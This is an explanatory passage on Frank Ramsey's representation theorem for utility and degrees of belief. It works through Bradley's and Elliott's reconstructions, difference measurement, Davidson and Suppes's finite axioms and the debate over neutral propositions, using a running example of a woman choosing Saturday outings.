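A more serious omission is that axiom 3 covers only indifference. Ramsey assumes that preference arranges the values in a series, but he has no axiom to exclude a person who prefers the mountains to the seaside, the seaside to the city, and the city to the mountains. Bradley therefore adds *completeness*, which requires that of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. He also makes "at least as good as" transitive, and strengthens the interchange axiom and axiom 4 to cover that relation.

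Ramsey lists a few small theorems among the axioms without proving them. He does not prove the main result either, so Elliott calls it a conjecture. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn credits Johann Pfanzagl with completing Ramsey's outline in 1967 and 1968. Bradley's reconstruction shows how to prove the main result by reducing the problem to one in the general theory of measurement.

### Treating steps as quantities

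This theory owes much to Hölder (1901), *The axioms of quantity and the theory of measurement*. According to Michell (1997), people had measured things since ancient times, but no one said explicitly what structure an attribute must have to be measurable until the late nineteenth century, and Hölder's seven axioms are the best-known answer. When an attribute has this structure, a real number can express the ratio between any two amounts of it.

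Luce and Suppes explain that theories of this type need a way to compare objects and a way to combine them. We can't lay a day in the mountains end to end with a day in the garden, as we can with rods, but we can combine steps in utility. The step from home to the city, followed by the step from the city to the mountains, makes up the step from home to the mountains. Bradley argues that Ramsey was implicitly applying Hölder's theory to these steps, and thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work. However, Ramsey cites the physicist Norman Campbell on the physical meaning of addition.

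David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out the conditions for measuring steps in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). We write (a, b) ≽ (c, d) if the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c. On Bradley's definition, this means that the agent likes (a if P; d if not) at least as much as (b if P; c if not). The outcomes, with this ordering of the steps between them, form an *algebraic difference structure* if they meet five conditions:

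1. Of any two steps, one is at least as large as the other, and the ordering is transitive.
2. If (a, b) ≽ (c, d), then (d, c) ≽ (b, a).
3. If (a, b) ≽ (a′, b′) and (b, c) ≽ (b′, c′), then (a, c) ≽ (a′, c′).
4. If (a, b) ≽ (c, d) ≽ (a, a), then there are outcomes x and y such that (a, x) ≈ (c, d) ≈ (y, b).
5. Every standard sequence that stays within fixed bounds is finite.

Condition 2 means that reversing the direction of two steps also reverses which is larger, just as 5 is more than 3 but −5 is less than −3. Under condition 3, larger steps add up to a larger total. Condition 4 lets us mark off a smaller step inside a larger one, starting from either end.

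Ramsey's axioms, as Bradley strengthens them, guarantee all five conditions. Condition 1 holds because the agent can compare any two gambles and because axiom 4 makes the ordering of steps transitive. Condition 2 follows from the interchange axiom, because it involves the same comparison of gambles with P and not-P exchanged. The fourth-outcome axiom guarantees that the x and y in condition 4 exist, and condition 5 is the Archimedean axiom.

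Condition 3 takes more work. By definition, (a, b) ≽ (a′, b′) means that the agent likes (a if P; b′ if not) at least as much as (b if P; a′ if not). She doesn't mind exchanging the prizes in the second gamble, so she also likes (a if P; b′ if not) at least as much as (a′ if P; b if not), which means that (a, a′) ≽ (b, b′). In the same way, (b, c) ≽ (b′, c′) gives us (b, b′) ≽ (c, c′). By transitivity, (a, a′) ≽ (c, c′), and exchanging prizes again gives (a, c) ≽ (a′, c′). The proof relies on the exchange property, which Ramsey announced but did not list among his axioms.

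### The utility theorem

Krantz and his co-authors prove that any algebraic difference structure has a numerical scale, unique except for its zero and unit. Applied to preferences, their result becomes the first half of Ramsey's representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy the strengthened axioms, then there is a function des that assigns a real number to every outcome, such that for all outcomes a, b, c and d and every neutral half-probability proposition P,

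des(a) − des(b) ≥ des(c) − des(d)

if and only if the agent likes (a if P; d if not) at least as much as (b if P; c if not). If des′ is another function that meets this condition, then des′ = k × des + m for some positive number k and some number m.

The pairing of the outcomes is easy to get wrong. As printed, Bradley's statement of the theorem pairs a with b and c with d, which doesn't agree with his own definition of differences. The mountains are better than the seaside by as much as the garden is better than home, so that pairing would make the woman indifferent between (M if P; S if not) and (G if P; H if not), but she clearly prefers the first gamble.

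The theorem also covers her preferences among sure outcomes. If we replace c with b and d with a, the two gambles become a for certain and b for certain. The inequality becomes des(a) − des(b) ≥ des(b) − des(a), which holds exactly when des(a) ≥ des(b). So she likes a at least as much as b exactly when the utility of a is at least that of b.

We can show that such a function exists by counting steps. Take the step from home to the mountains as the unit, and suppose we want to find the utility of a day at the museum. We choose a small step and count how many copies of it fit between home and the mountains, and how many fit between home and the museum. Condition 4 lets us mark off the copies, and condition 5 guarantees that we will finish counting. Suppose the museum belongs at 0.4, though we don't know this yet. If 4 copies of the small step make up the unit, only 1 fits between home and the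 museum, so the museum's utility is between 1/4 and 2/4. If 16 copies make up the unit, only 6 fit, so the utility is between 0.375 and 0.4375. With 1,024 copies, 409 fit, and the range is from about 0.3994 to 0.4004. As the steps shrink, the two ends of the range approach a single number, which we take as the utility.

We can always find small enough steps. If there is a smallest step, every other step must be a whole number of copies of it, because any remainder would be a smaller step, so the counts are exact. If there is no smallest step, every step contains a smaller one, and either that smaller step or the remainder is at most half the size of the original. Repeating this reduces the step size by at least half each time.

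The numbers are also additive. By condition 3, if 8 copies fit between a and b and 5 fit between b and c, then about 13 fit between a and c. Leftover pieces may make the count off by one, but the effect of this error vanishes as the steps shrink.

Any other function that fits the same preferences must assign the same size to every copy of a small step. It therefore gives the same counts and ratios between differences, and can differ from des only in its zero point and unit.

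### Making do with finitely many outcomes

This proof uses the fourth-outcome axiom but not the midpoint or continuity axioms, which matter for Ramsey's further claim that there is a value for every real number. But the fourth-outcome axiom is stronger than condition 4, which only requires us to mark off small steps inside larger ones that already exist. The five outings meet condition 4 by themselves because they are evenly spaced, so utility can have a scale even if there are only finitely many outcomes.

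Davidson and Suppes (1956) built a theory on this possibility in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*. They were running experiments on choice, and objected that Ramsey's axioms require infinitely many comparisons, which no one can make. Physicists also assume infinite sets, such as all the moments in an interval of time, but they can defend this assumption by pointing to the accurate measurements their theories make possible. Davidson and Suppes saw no comparable evidence yet for the measurement of desire.

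Like Ramsey, they start with an event that the agent considers as likely as not, and one of their twelve axioms is the exchange condition missing from his list. They replace his structural axioms about outcomes with the axiom that if y comes immediately below x in the agent's ranking, and v immediately below u, then the step from y to x equals the step from v to u. The observer can then assign utilities by counting down from the top, with 4 for the mountains, 3 for the seaside, 2 for the city, 1 for the garden and 0 for home.

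Davidson and Suppes also exclude sure outcomes, so the agent always chooses between two gambles on the same event. Any fixed value she attaches to gambling, positive or negative, applies to both options and cancels out. The woman who broke axiom 4 because she disliked suspense can therefore satisfy all twelve of Davidson and Suppes's axioms. They admit that real attitudes to gambling are more complicated than a fixed bonus or penalty.

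Because they exclude sure outcomes, they need at least five outcomes to guarantee a unique scale. Suppose we leave out home and keep the other four outings. The only informative comparison on P is then between (M if P; G if not) and (S if P; C if not). The woman's indifference shows that the step from the seaside to the mountains equals the step from the garden to the city, but we learn nothing about the step between the city and the seaside. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do 10, 9, 1 and 0. We could settle the matter by comparing (M if P; C if not) with a certain day at the seaside, but that is just the type of comparison Davidson and Suppes exclude. If we bring home back in, two more comparisons become available:

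- She is indifferent between (S if P; H if not) and (C if P; G if not), so the step from the city to the seaside equals the step from home to the garden.
- She is indifferent between (M if P; H if not) and (S if P; G if not), so the step from the seaside to the mountains also equals the step from home to the garden.

All four steps must therefore be equal.

The theory's main drawback is that it requires even spacing. If we replaced the city with the museum, at 0.4, the woman would break the axiom about neighbours while still maximising expected utility. The experimenter has to find a list of outcomes that the agent happens to space evenly, and a failure may only mean that they chose the wrong list. Other arrangements can also fix a scale. If we allow sure outcomes again, the mountains, seaside, city and home are enough, because the seaside is halfway between the mountains and the city, and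 the city is halfway between the mountains and home. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) examines this problem for any finite list of objects and various sets of comparisons between the gaps. Davidson and Suppes's axiom has the advantage of being easy to state.

The theory also limits which degrees of belief we can measure. Suppose the woman is indifferent between (M if R; H if not) and (C if R; S if not), where R is the proposition that the early train runs. If she chooses the first gamble over the second, she gains two steps if R is true and loses three if it is false. For these to balance, bel(R) must be 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. In general, this method gives degrees of belief of the form m/(m + n), where m and n are numbers of steps. With five outcomes, neither number can exceed 4, so there are only thirteen possible degrees of belief, counting 0 and 1 but not including 0.7, for example.

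As a result, the degrees of belief need not add up. If she believes to degree 1/4 that one horse will win a race, and to degree 1/5 that another will, she should believe to degree 9/20 that one or the other will win. But no comparison among five outcomes can yield 9/20. Davidson and Suppes accept this and call their measure of belief non-additive. With N outcomes and enough events, they can get a degree of belief within 1/(N + 1) of any number between 0 and 1. Using 99 outcomes brings them within a hundredth, though some sums will still be missing.

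## From utilities to degrees of belief

Davidson and Suppes could measure only certain degrees of belief because they had so few outcomes. Ramsey assumed an outcome at every point on the utility scale, so he could measure every degree of belief. At this stage the observer already knows the agent's utilities, so the equation given by a single indifference has one unknown, the degree of belief, instead of two.

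Suppose the agent is not indifferent between a and b, and likes some outcome c exactly as much as the gamble (a if P; b if not). By the expected-utility rule,

des(c) = bel(P) × des(a) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(b).

If we subtract des(b) from both sides and divide by des(a) − des(b), we get

bel(P) = (des(c) − des(b)) / (des(a) − des(b)).

This is Ramsey's definition of degree of belief. It measures the gamble's position on the utility scale from b to a. If the gamble is as good as an outcome nine-tenths of the way from b to a, the agent believes P to degree 0.9.

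Ramsey remarked that this is roughly the old method of betting odds, with differences in utility in place of money. An agent who gives up c for the gamble gains des(a) − des(c) if P is true and loses des(c) − des(b) if P is false. The old method calculated the degree of belief by dividing the possible loss by the sum of the loss and the gain. That sum is des(a) − des(b), so the two formulas agree. Unlike an extra pound, a unit of utility is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

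### Including the weather in the outcomes

Let P be the proposition that it rains tomorrow, the woman's free Saturday. Rain is not a neutral proposition for her, because a wet day in the mountains has a utility of only 0.5, which is why the exchange test failed. The formula for bel(P) avoids the problem because it needs only one gamble, in which a always comes with rain and b always comes without it. So we can include rain in the description of a and dry weather in the description of b, and use the utilities of the days she would get. Ramsey made this change in a footnote, adding that "P need no longer be ethically neutral".

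Suppose she likes a gamble that gives her a wet day in the mountains if it rains and a dry day at home if it doesn't exactly as much as an outcome with a utility of 0.375. Since a wet day in the mountains has a utility of 0.5, she believes in rain to degree 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. An observer who ignored the weather and gave the mountains a utility of 1 would wrongly conclude that her degree of belief is 0.375.

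To keep the same utilities, we can give each outing a wet version and a dry version that she likes equally. A wet day in the mountains might have a utility of 1 if an old friend came along and they had lunch at a good inn. From here on, M, S, C, G and H each stand for the outing's wet version if it rains and its dry version if it doesn't. If she receives an outing for certain, we can use either version.

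Now suppose she likes S exactly as much as (M if P; H if not). Then

bel(P) = (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75.

The observer who put the mountains at 80 and home at 40 has the seaside at 70 and also gets (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75. In general, replacing des with k × des + m doesn't change bel(P), because the m cancels within each difference and the k cancels between the numerator and denominator.

Ramsey thought that his definition did not cover beliefs the agent holds with certainty. Elliott considers this a mistake. If the woman is certain it will rain, she likes the gamble exactly as much as M, and the formula gives 1. The formula fails only for propositions that could not have been false, or could not have been true. For example, if the proposition is that it either rains or stays dry, b would have to be an outcome in which it does neither, and there is no such outcome. Elliott assigns 1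 to propositions that could not have been false and 0 to those that could not have been true.

The formula alone doesn't keep the answer between 0 and 1. If the woman hated suspense so much that she liked the gamble on M and H only as much as an outcome with utility −0.1, her degree of belief in rain would be −0.1. We therefore need to assume that a gamble never ranks above its better prize or below its worse one. Elliott makes this an axiom and thinks Ramsey took it for granted. The formula also requires an outcome that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble, since otherwise c has no value.

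### One degree of belief for all prizes

The observer could have used other prizes. If the woman believes in rain to degree 0.75, then (S if P; G if not) must be worth

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625,

which is halfway between the city and the seaside. Suppose she likes this gamble only as much as C. The formula then gives (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or 0.5. Her attitude to one gamble puts her belief in rain at 0.75 and her attitude to the other puts it at 0.5, so no single number can be her degree of belief.

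Ramsey excluded such cases by assuming that the definition gives the same answer for all suitable prizes. We can call this the *independence condition*. Let a and a′ be outcomes that include the truth of P, and b and b′ outcomes that include its falsity. Suppose the agent is not indifferent between a and b, or between a′ and b′. If she likes c exactly as much as (a if P; b if not), and c′ exactly as much as (a′ if P; b′ if not), then

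(des(c) − des(b)) / (des(a) − des(b)) = (des(c′) − des(b′)) / (des(a′) − des(b′)).

So if one gamble on rain lies three-quarters of the way from its dry-weather prize to its wet-weather prize, every gamble on rain must, even when the dry-weather prize is the better one. For example, the gamble (H if P; M if not) should lie three-quarters of the way down from the mountains to home, so she should like it exactly as much as the garden.

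Ramsey's eight axioms do not guarantee this. Apart from requiring indifference to be transitive, they restrict only sure outcomes and gambles on half-probability propositions. The woman could satisfy all eight and still like (S if P; G if not) only as much as the city. Elliott states the condition in terms of utilities because he sees no straightforward way to state it using preferences alone.

A coin toss shows what the condition requires of her preferences. Suppose she gets (M if P; H if not) if the coin lands heads, and the city whatever the weather if it lands tails. She likes the gamble on M and H as much as the seaside, so the arrangement should be worth an even chance of the seaside or the city, which is 0.625. We can also value it by considering the weather first. If it rains, she has an even chance of the mountains or the city, which is as good as the seaside. If it stays dry, she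 has an even chance of home or the city, which is as good as the garden. So the arrangement should be worth as much as (S if P; G if not). If she likes that gamble only as much as the city, she values the arrangement differently depending on whether she considers the coin or the weather first.

This argument assumes that she thinks the coin equally likely to land heads in any weather, and that she doesn't care which uncertainty she resolves first. Suppose her preferences fit this pattern for every gamble on rain, she ranks each gamble between its two prizes, and there are outcomes at every utility. Then the independence condition follows, because the only rule for valuing gambles that respects all these midpoints and stays between the prizes is a weighted average with the same weights for all prizes.

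When the stakes are higher, a woman who breaks the condition might be more hopeful about rain, or she might be more willing to take risks. We cannot tell which from the two gambles alone.

### Belief on a supposition

Ramsey also wanted to measure how strongly someone believes Q on the supposition that P is true. We can write this *conditional degree of belief* as bel(Q given P). The woman believes to degree 0.6 that the early train will run, but she may be less confident if she supposes that it rains.

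To measure this, Ramsey used a gamble with three parts. We ask the agent to compare

(c if P; b if not-P) and (a if P and Q; d if P and not-Q; b if not-P).

As before, each prize includes the conditions under which she receives it. Both options give her b if P is false, so she has to decide only what she would rather have if P is true. In that case she gets c from one option and a gamble on Q from the other. If she is indifferent between the two options, but not between a and d, then

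bel(Q given P) = (des(c) − des(d)) / (des(a) − des(d)).

Let R be the proposition that the early train runs, and suppose the woman is indifferent between (C if P; G if not-P) and (M if P and R; H if P and not-R; G if not-P). Then bel(R given P) is (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 0.5. Here too, Ramsey has to assume that the answer does not depend on the choice of prizes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belief conditional on P to a bet that is valid only if P is true. Suppose P is that it will rain. If an agent is certain that it will not, she expects to get b from either option and will be indifferent between them whatever c is, so she has no conditional degree of belief to measure.

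Ramsey warned against confusing bel(Q given P) with the degree to which the agent would believe Q if she learned P. Learning P might, for psychological reasons, change her whole system of beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, a person is about to pick a card from a pile that contains three kings, two of them red. Before she looks, her degree of belief that the card is red, given that it is a king, is 2/3. But if she picks a king and looks at it, she will see its colour and no longer believe to degree 2/3 that it is red.

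Textbooks often define bel(Q given P) as bel(P and Q) divided by bel(P). Ramsey's three-part gamble involves only the utilities of a, c and d, so the observer can find the conditional degree of belief without knowing how strongly the agent believes P. This is useful when P is something the agent is still deciding whether to do, because she may have a firm opinion about what would follow if she did it but no definite degree of belief that she will.

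### Deriving the laws of probability

Ramsey used these definitions to derive four laws:

1. bel(P) + bel(not-P) = 1
2. bel(Q given P) + bel(not-Q given P) = 1
3. bel(P and Q) = bel(P) × bel(Q given P)
4. bel(P and Q) + bel(P and not-Q) = bel(P)

For law 1, suppose the agent likes c exactly as much as (a if P; b if not). We can also regard this as a gamble on not-P, which gives her b if not-P is true and a if it is false. The formula then gives

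bel(not-P) = (des(c) − des(a)) / (des(b) − des(a)) = (des(a) − des(c)) / (des(a) − des(b)).

When we add bel(P), the des(c) terms cancel and the total is 1. The woman therefore believes to degree 0.25 that it will stay dry.

This law is easy to derive because the rule behind the formula already gives not-P a weight of 1 − bel(P), as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out. The derivation also treats (a if P; b if not-P) and (b if not-P; a if P) as the same option. Bradley takes this for granted, but Elliott states it as a separate condition. Without it, an agent might value the two descriptions differently, and her degrees of belief in P and not-P might not add up to 1.

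Law 2 follows in the same way if we exchange a and d in the three-part gamble.

To prove law 3, Ramsey replaced one option with another that the agent likes equally, until he arrived at a gamble on "P and Q". A simplified version uses the rain and the train. Suppose the woman gets the mountains if it rains and the train runs, and otherwise stays at home:

1. We can write this as (M if P and R; H if P and not-R; H if not-P).
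2. Since bel(R given P) is 0.5, she likes it exactly as much as (C if P; H if not-P).
3. Since bel(P) is 0.75, she likes that gamble exactly as much as an outcome with a utility of 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375.

Indifference is transitive, so she likes the original gamble exactly as much as the outcome at 0.375. By the formula, bel(P and R) is 0.375. The same steps work for other numbers. If bel(P) is x and bel(Q given P) is y, we replace the city with an outcome at y and finish with an outcome at xy.

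For law 4, we apply law 3 to "P and Q" and to "P and not-Q". The two products add up to

bel(P) × (bel(Q given P) + bel(not-Q given P)),

and by law 2 the sum in brackets is 1. The woman believes to degree 0.375 that it will rain and the train will run, and to degree 0.375 that it will rain and the train will not run. Together these make 0.75, her degree of belief in rain. Her belief in the train as a whole is 0.6, which leaves 0.225 for a dry day on which it runs. Dividing by 0.25, her degree of belief in a dry day, we find that she is 0.9 confident of the train if it stays dry.

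The usual rule for adding probabilities follows from law 4. If P and Q cannot both be true, we can divide "P or Q" into the case where P is true and the case where P is false. The first case is P and the second is Q, so bel(P or Q) = bel(P) + bel(Q). Davidson and Suppes had to give up this rule.

The three-part gambles are essential here. Elliott shows that his own axioms, even with the independence condition, allow an agent to be more confident of a stronger proposition than of a weaker one. For example, the woman could prefer that her day in the mountains depend on "it rains and the train runs" rather than on "it rains". This is possible because two-part gambles on different propositions can be ranked almost independently of each other.

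Elliott can exclude this preference by adding a *monotonicity* condition, under which making the better prize depend on a weaker proposition never makes a gamble worse. But monotonicity still does not make degrees of belief additive. In a race that exactly one of three horses will win, someone might believe to degree 0.2 of each horse that it will win, and to degree 0.8 of each pair that it includes the winner. She is more confident of each pair than of either horse in it, and her degrees of belief in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, but her degrees of belief in the two horses of a pair add up to 0.4 instead of 0.8. Ramsey's laws for conditional belief rule this out. By law 3, her degree of belief in either horse, given that one of the pair wins, would have to be 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, but by law 2 the two conditional degrees of belief must add up to 1.

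### The full expected-utility representation

We can now state the full result for gambles with two prizes. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy the strengthened axioms and the independence condition. Suppose also that for every gamble there is an outcome she likes exactly as much, and that no gamble ranks above its better prize or below its worse one. Then there are a function des for outcomes and gambles and a function bel for propositions, with values from 0 to 1, such that

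des(a if P; b if not) = bel(P) × des(a) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(b)

whenever a includes the truth of P and b its falsity. She likes one option at least as much as another exactly when its utility is at least as high. The function bel is unique, and des is unique except for its zero and unit. Elliott proves a theorem of this form from his own revised axioms.

To prove the equation, we use the utility scale to give each gamble the utility of an outcome the agent likes exactly as much. Because her preferences are transitive, these utilities match her ranking of the gambles. If a and b differ in utility, the equation is the definition of bel(P) rearranged, and the independence condition lets us use the same bel(P) for all prizes. If a and b have the same utility, the gamble must have that utility too, and so does any weighted average of the two utilities, so the equation still holds.

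Bradley's formal statement of Ramsey's theorem covers only the utilities, and he points out that Ramsey's method presupposes the expected-utility rule. For gambles on a neutral half-probability proposition, the axioms do make the gamble worth the midpoint of its prizes. For other propositions, we get the rule by defining bel to fit it and then requiring that the definition always give the same answer. The parts of the result therefore have different sources:

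| Part of the result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Utilities for outcomes, on an interval scale | Proved from the strengthened axioms |
| Utilities for gambles | Assumption that every gamble has an equally good outcome |
| Degrees of belief between 0 and 1 | Assumption that gambles rank between their prizes |
| The same degree of belief for all prizes | Independence condition |
| bel(P) + bel(not-P) = 1 | Built into the definition of bel |
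| bel(P and Q) = bel(P) × bel(Q given P) | Proved from the two definitions of belief, their independence conditions and a sufficient supply of outcomes |

The result still has content, because a single comparison commits the agent to many others. Once she says that the gamble on M and H is as good as the seaside, the theory predicts the value she gives every other two-prize gamble on rain, and her answers may contradict that prediction.

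Ramsey also claimed that the laws of probability are "necessarily true of any consistent set of degrees of belief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether he proved this. Someone with no neutral propositions is not inconsistent, and the assumption that preferences follow expected utility needs its own justification. Ramsey argued separately that anyone who broke the laws could be made to lose no matter what happened.

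### Good and bad outcomes in any weather

The proof of law 3 needed a wet day in the city with a utility of exactly 0.5. If the woman's degree of belief in the train given rain had been 0.37, the proof would have needed a wet day with a utility of 0.37. Ramsey therefore assumed that for any proposition P and any value, there are two worlds with that value, one where P is true and one where P is false. He did not say why he needed this assumption, but Bradley explains that the proof that degrees of belief add up depends on it.

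Bradley also argues that the assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework, and refers to an earlier paper of his for the details. One conflict arises when P is a complete description of a single world. P is then true only in that world, which has only one value, so there cannot be a world for each value in which P is true.

Bradley solves this by treating outcomes as propositions that can always be made more specific, rather than as worlds. He can then replace Ramsey's assumption with *conditionalism*, the principle that for any propositions P and Q there is a proposition Z such that the agent is indifferent between "P and Z" and Q. In our earlier example, a wet day in the mountains was worse for the woman than a dry one, but adding her friend and the lunch made it just as good. With conditionalism, Bradley can prove that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

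He defends the principle by arguing that nothing is good or bad in itself, but only under certain conditions. However good or bad a possibility is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it is not. This is plausible for rain and trains, but less plausible for propositions about how well things go. Let P be the proposition that Saturday turns out worse for the woman, all things considered, than staying at home. No detail we add can make P as good as a day in the mountains, because any detail that did so would make P false. A defender of conditionalism could exclude propositions about the agent's preferences, but would then need another way to measure her belief in them.

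For any particular pair of propositions, we need much less than conditionalism. To derive law 3 for the rain and the train, we need a better prize for a wet day when the train runs, and two worse prizes of equal utility, one for a wet day when it doesn't run and one for a dry day. We also need a wet-day prize with a utility at the right point between those of the better and worse prizes. These prizes could all have utilities between 0.5 and 0.51.

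## Whether neutral propositions exist, and a theorem that does without them

We could measure the woman's belief in rain even though she cares about the weather, because each prize specified whether it rained. But we built the utility scale for that measurement with a coin toss, and we assumed that she did not care how the coin landed. Ramsey's method cannot start without a proposition that is neutral in this way, and neither can several later methods, including Davidson and Suppes's. Elliott argues that the usual definitions of neutrality either rule such propositions out or give us no reason to think they exist. He then proves a theorem similar to Ramsey's that does not need them.

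### Ramsey's definition and a bet on somebody's hair

Ramsey's own definition relies on logical atomism, Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that all propositions are combinations of atomic propositions, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. A possible world is then determined by which atomic propositions are true in it, and for every world there is another that differs from it in the truth of just one atomic proposition.

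Ramsey calls an atomic proposition neutral if the agent is always indifferent between two worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true. He calls a compound proposition neutral if all its atomic parts are neutral.

The philosopher Howard Sobel argued in 1998 that almost nobody has neutral propositions in this sense. His example is the proposition that Dan Quayle, the former American vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel does not care about Quayle's hair, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on it, and in those worlds he cares a good deal. He could say the same of any other proposition.

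Elliott replies that Ramsey allows only one thing to change between the two worlds. Suppose Sobel has bet on an even number and collected his winnings. In the world that differs only in the hair, the number is odd, but he has still made the same bet and collected the same money. The bet therefore gives him no reason to prefer either world.

This reply works if Sobel cares only about the money. Suppose instead that he collects nothing in either world. He has lost fairly if the number is odd but been cheated if it is even, and he may well mind being cheated more. So the objection still has some force when people care about fair dealing.

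The reliance on atomism is a bigger problem, since few philosophers now accept it. Without atomism, we can't easily make sense of two worlds that differ in a single proposition. If the coin had landed tails, for example, the person who tossed it would have seen and remembered something different. Ramsey believed he could restate his theory without atomism, but he did not show how.

The definition also has the odd consequence that two sentences can be true in exactly the same worlds even though only one of them is neutral. Elliott credits this point to Rachael Briggs. "The coin landed heads" may be neutral for the woman while "the coin landed heads, and it either rains or doesn't" is not, because the second sentence has rain among its parts.

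### Neutrality towards every proposition

Bradley's definition doesn't require atomism. It makes P neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent is indifferent between Q, (P and Q) and (not-P and Q). We have to restrict this to propositions Q that are compatible with both P and not-P, as Elliott does. The proposition that the coin landed heads seems to be neutral by this definition. If Q is the proposition that there are dogs, for example, the woman won't care whether the coin also landed heads.

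Bradley left gambles out of the definition because he knew that an agent would care about the coin if she held a gamble on it. But we can use "and" and "or" to build an ordinary proposition that works like a gamble. In Elliott's counterexample, Q is the proposition that either the coin lands heads and she receives $100,000, or it lands tails and she gets a kick in the shins. Q is compatible with both heads and tails. If we add heads to Q, she gets the money, and if we add tails, she gets the kick. She is not indifferent between these outcomes, so the coin is not neutral.

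Nothing here depends on coins or on the size of the prizes. Suppose P is neutral by Bradley's definition, and let a and b be any two propositions compatible with both P and not-P. Let Q be the proposition "(a and P) or (b and not-P)". Then:

1. (P and Q) amounts to (a and P), which is as good as a, because P is neutral.
2. (not-P and Q) amounts to (b and not-P), which is as good as b, for the same reason.
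3. P is also neutral towards Q, so (P and Q) is as good as (not-P and Q).
4. Therefore a is as good as b.

An agent who had a neutral proposition in this sense would have to like all such a and b equally. The exchange test would then be useless, because it needs one outcome that she prefers to another. The coin also isn't close enough to neutral for practical purposes, since we can make the gap between the money and the kick as wide as we like.

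### Neutrality towards outcomes only

The definition we applied to the coin is narrower. It requires only that P make no difference to *outcomes* that leave P open. This blocks the counterexample, because "heads and $100,000, or tails and a kick" doesn't specify whether the woman gets the money, something she cares about. It is therefore not an outcome, and nobody can offer it as a prize.

Bets still pose a problem. Suppose the woman spends a day in the mountains with £50 staked on the coin landing heads. If we count this as an outcome that leaves the coin's result open, the coin is not neutral, because she would prefer that day with the coin landing heads. If we insist that the outcome specify whether she wins, it also settles how the coin landed. The coin can then stay neutral, but we can no longer use it to compare that day with others.

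Elliott shows that Ramsey must assume not just that a neutral half-probability proposition exists, but that every outcome leaves at least one such proposition open. Even to state that two equally good outcomes do not differ in value, Ramsey needs a gamble that yields the same outcome whether the neutral proposition is true or false.

A rational person could have no neutral propositions, and the expected-utility rule does not imply that she has any. Elliott calls the assumption that they exist a very shaky foundation for measurement and a worse one for a definition of belief. His verdict on measurement seems a little harsh, because an observer can look for a coin toss that a particular person doesn't care about and will often find one. His point about definition is stronger, because someone who cared slightly about every coin toss and die roll would still be more confident of some things than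 of others.

### Why complete worlds cannot change places

Ramsey first described his outcomes as complete worlds. A complete world settles whether P is true, so its utility already includes whatever the truth of P is worth to the agent. If Ramsey could have kept to complete worlds, he would not have needed P to be neutral.

The exchange test prevents this, because swapping the prizes would mean offering a world that includes heads as the prize for tails. So Ramsey left the coin out of the prizes and had to assume that leaving it out made no difference.

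Could the woman rank such an impossible gamble anyway? Elliott shows that this leads to contradictions if there is only one impossible proposition. Let M and H₁ be worlds with heads, with utilities of 1 and 0, and let H₂ be a world with tails and a utility of 0. The step up from H₁ to M equals the step up from H₂ to M. By Ramsey's definition of equal differences, she must therefore be indifferent between

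(M if heads; H₂ if tails) and (H₁ if heads; M if tails).

The gamble on M and H₂ has a utility of 0.5. In the other gamble H₁ contributes nothing, so the impossible prize, M on a toss that lands tails, must have a utility of 1. If we replace M with a world in the city that has a utility of 0.5, the same reasoning gives the impossible prize a utility of 0.5. Ramsey could avoid this problem only by supposing that people desire some impossibilities more than others.

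### Exchanging equally good prizes

Elliott's repair starts from the observation that the two gambles don't need to have the same prizes. Equally good prizes will do. Let a′ be an outcome as good as a, and b′ an outcome as good as b. Choose them so that a and b′ include the truth of P, while b and a′ include its falsity. Every prize then fits the condition under which the agent receives it. Suppose she prefers a to b but is indifferent between

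(a if P; b if not) and (b′ if P; a′ if not).

Write x for the utility of a and a′, y for the utility of b and b′, and z for bel(P). By the expected-utility rule,

xz + y(1 − z) = yz + x(1 − z),

which we can rearrange as (x − y)(2z − 1) = 0. As in the original test, x − y is not zero, so z must be 1/2.

P does not have to be neutral. Suppose the woman thinks her football team is as likely as not to win on Saturday. In the mountains she forgets about the match, and the day has utility 1 either way. At home she watches it, and the day has utility 0.2 if the team wins and 0 if it doesn't. The original exchange test fails here, because (M if the team wins; H if not) has an expected utility of 0.5 and (H if the team wins; M if not) has an expected utility of 0.6.

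To repair it, we make the day at home with a win slightly worse, perhaps by adding a headache, until she likes it exactly as much as a day at home without a win. Then we offer her these two gambles:

- the mountains if the team wins, and home if it doesn't
- home with a headache if the team wins, and the mountains if it doesn't

Both are worth 0.5, so she is indifferent, and the observer correctly concludes that her degree of belief is one half. The observer can match the prizes before knowing any utilities, since this only requires knowing which sure outcomes she is indifferent between.

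The same trick gives an ordering of differences. The step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c if she likes (a′ if P; d′ if not) at least as much as (b′ if Q; c′ if not). Here P and Q are half-probability propositions, and each primed letter is a version of that outcome that fits its condition. P and Q can differ, so the observer may use the football match for one gamble and a coin for the other.

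### The nine conditions and the theorem

Elliott's theorem has nine conditions. In the table, "half-probability proposition" means one that passes the repaired test.

| Condition | In words | Nearest thing in Ramsey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible gambles | The gambles are all those, and only those, whose prize for P includes the truth of P and whose other prize includes its falsity. | Nothing stated |
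| 2. Matching | For any outcomes a and b, there is a half-probability proposition P such that some outcome as good as a includes its truth and some outcome as good as b includes its falsity. | Neutral proposition |
| 3. Order | Preferences among outcomes and gambles are complete and transitive. | Transitive indifference |
| 4. Substitution | Two gambles on half-probability propositions are equally good if their prizes are equally good, in either order. | Interchange |
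| 5. Transitive differences | If one step is at least as large as another, and that one at least as large as a third, the first is at least as large as the third. | Transitive differences |
| 6. Fourth outcome | For any a, b and c, there is an outcome x such that the step from x to a equals the step from c to b. | Fourth outcome |
| 7. Archimedean | Every standard sequence within fixed bounds is finite. | Archimedean axiom |
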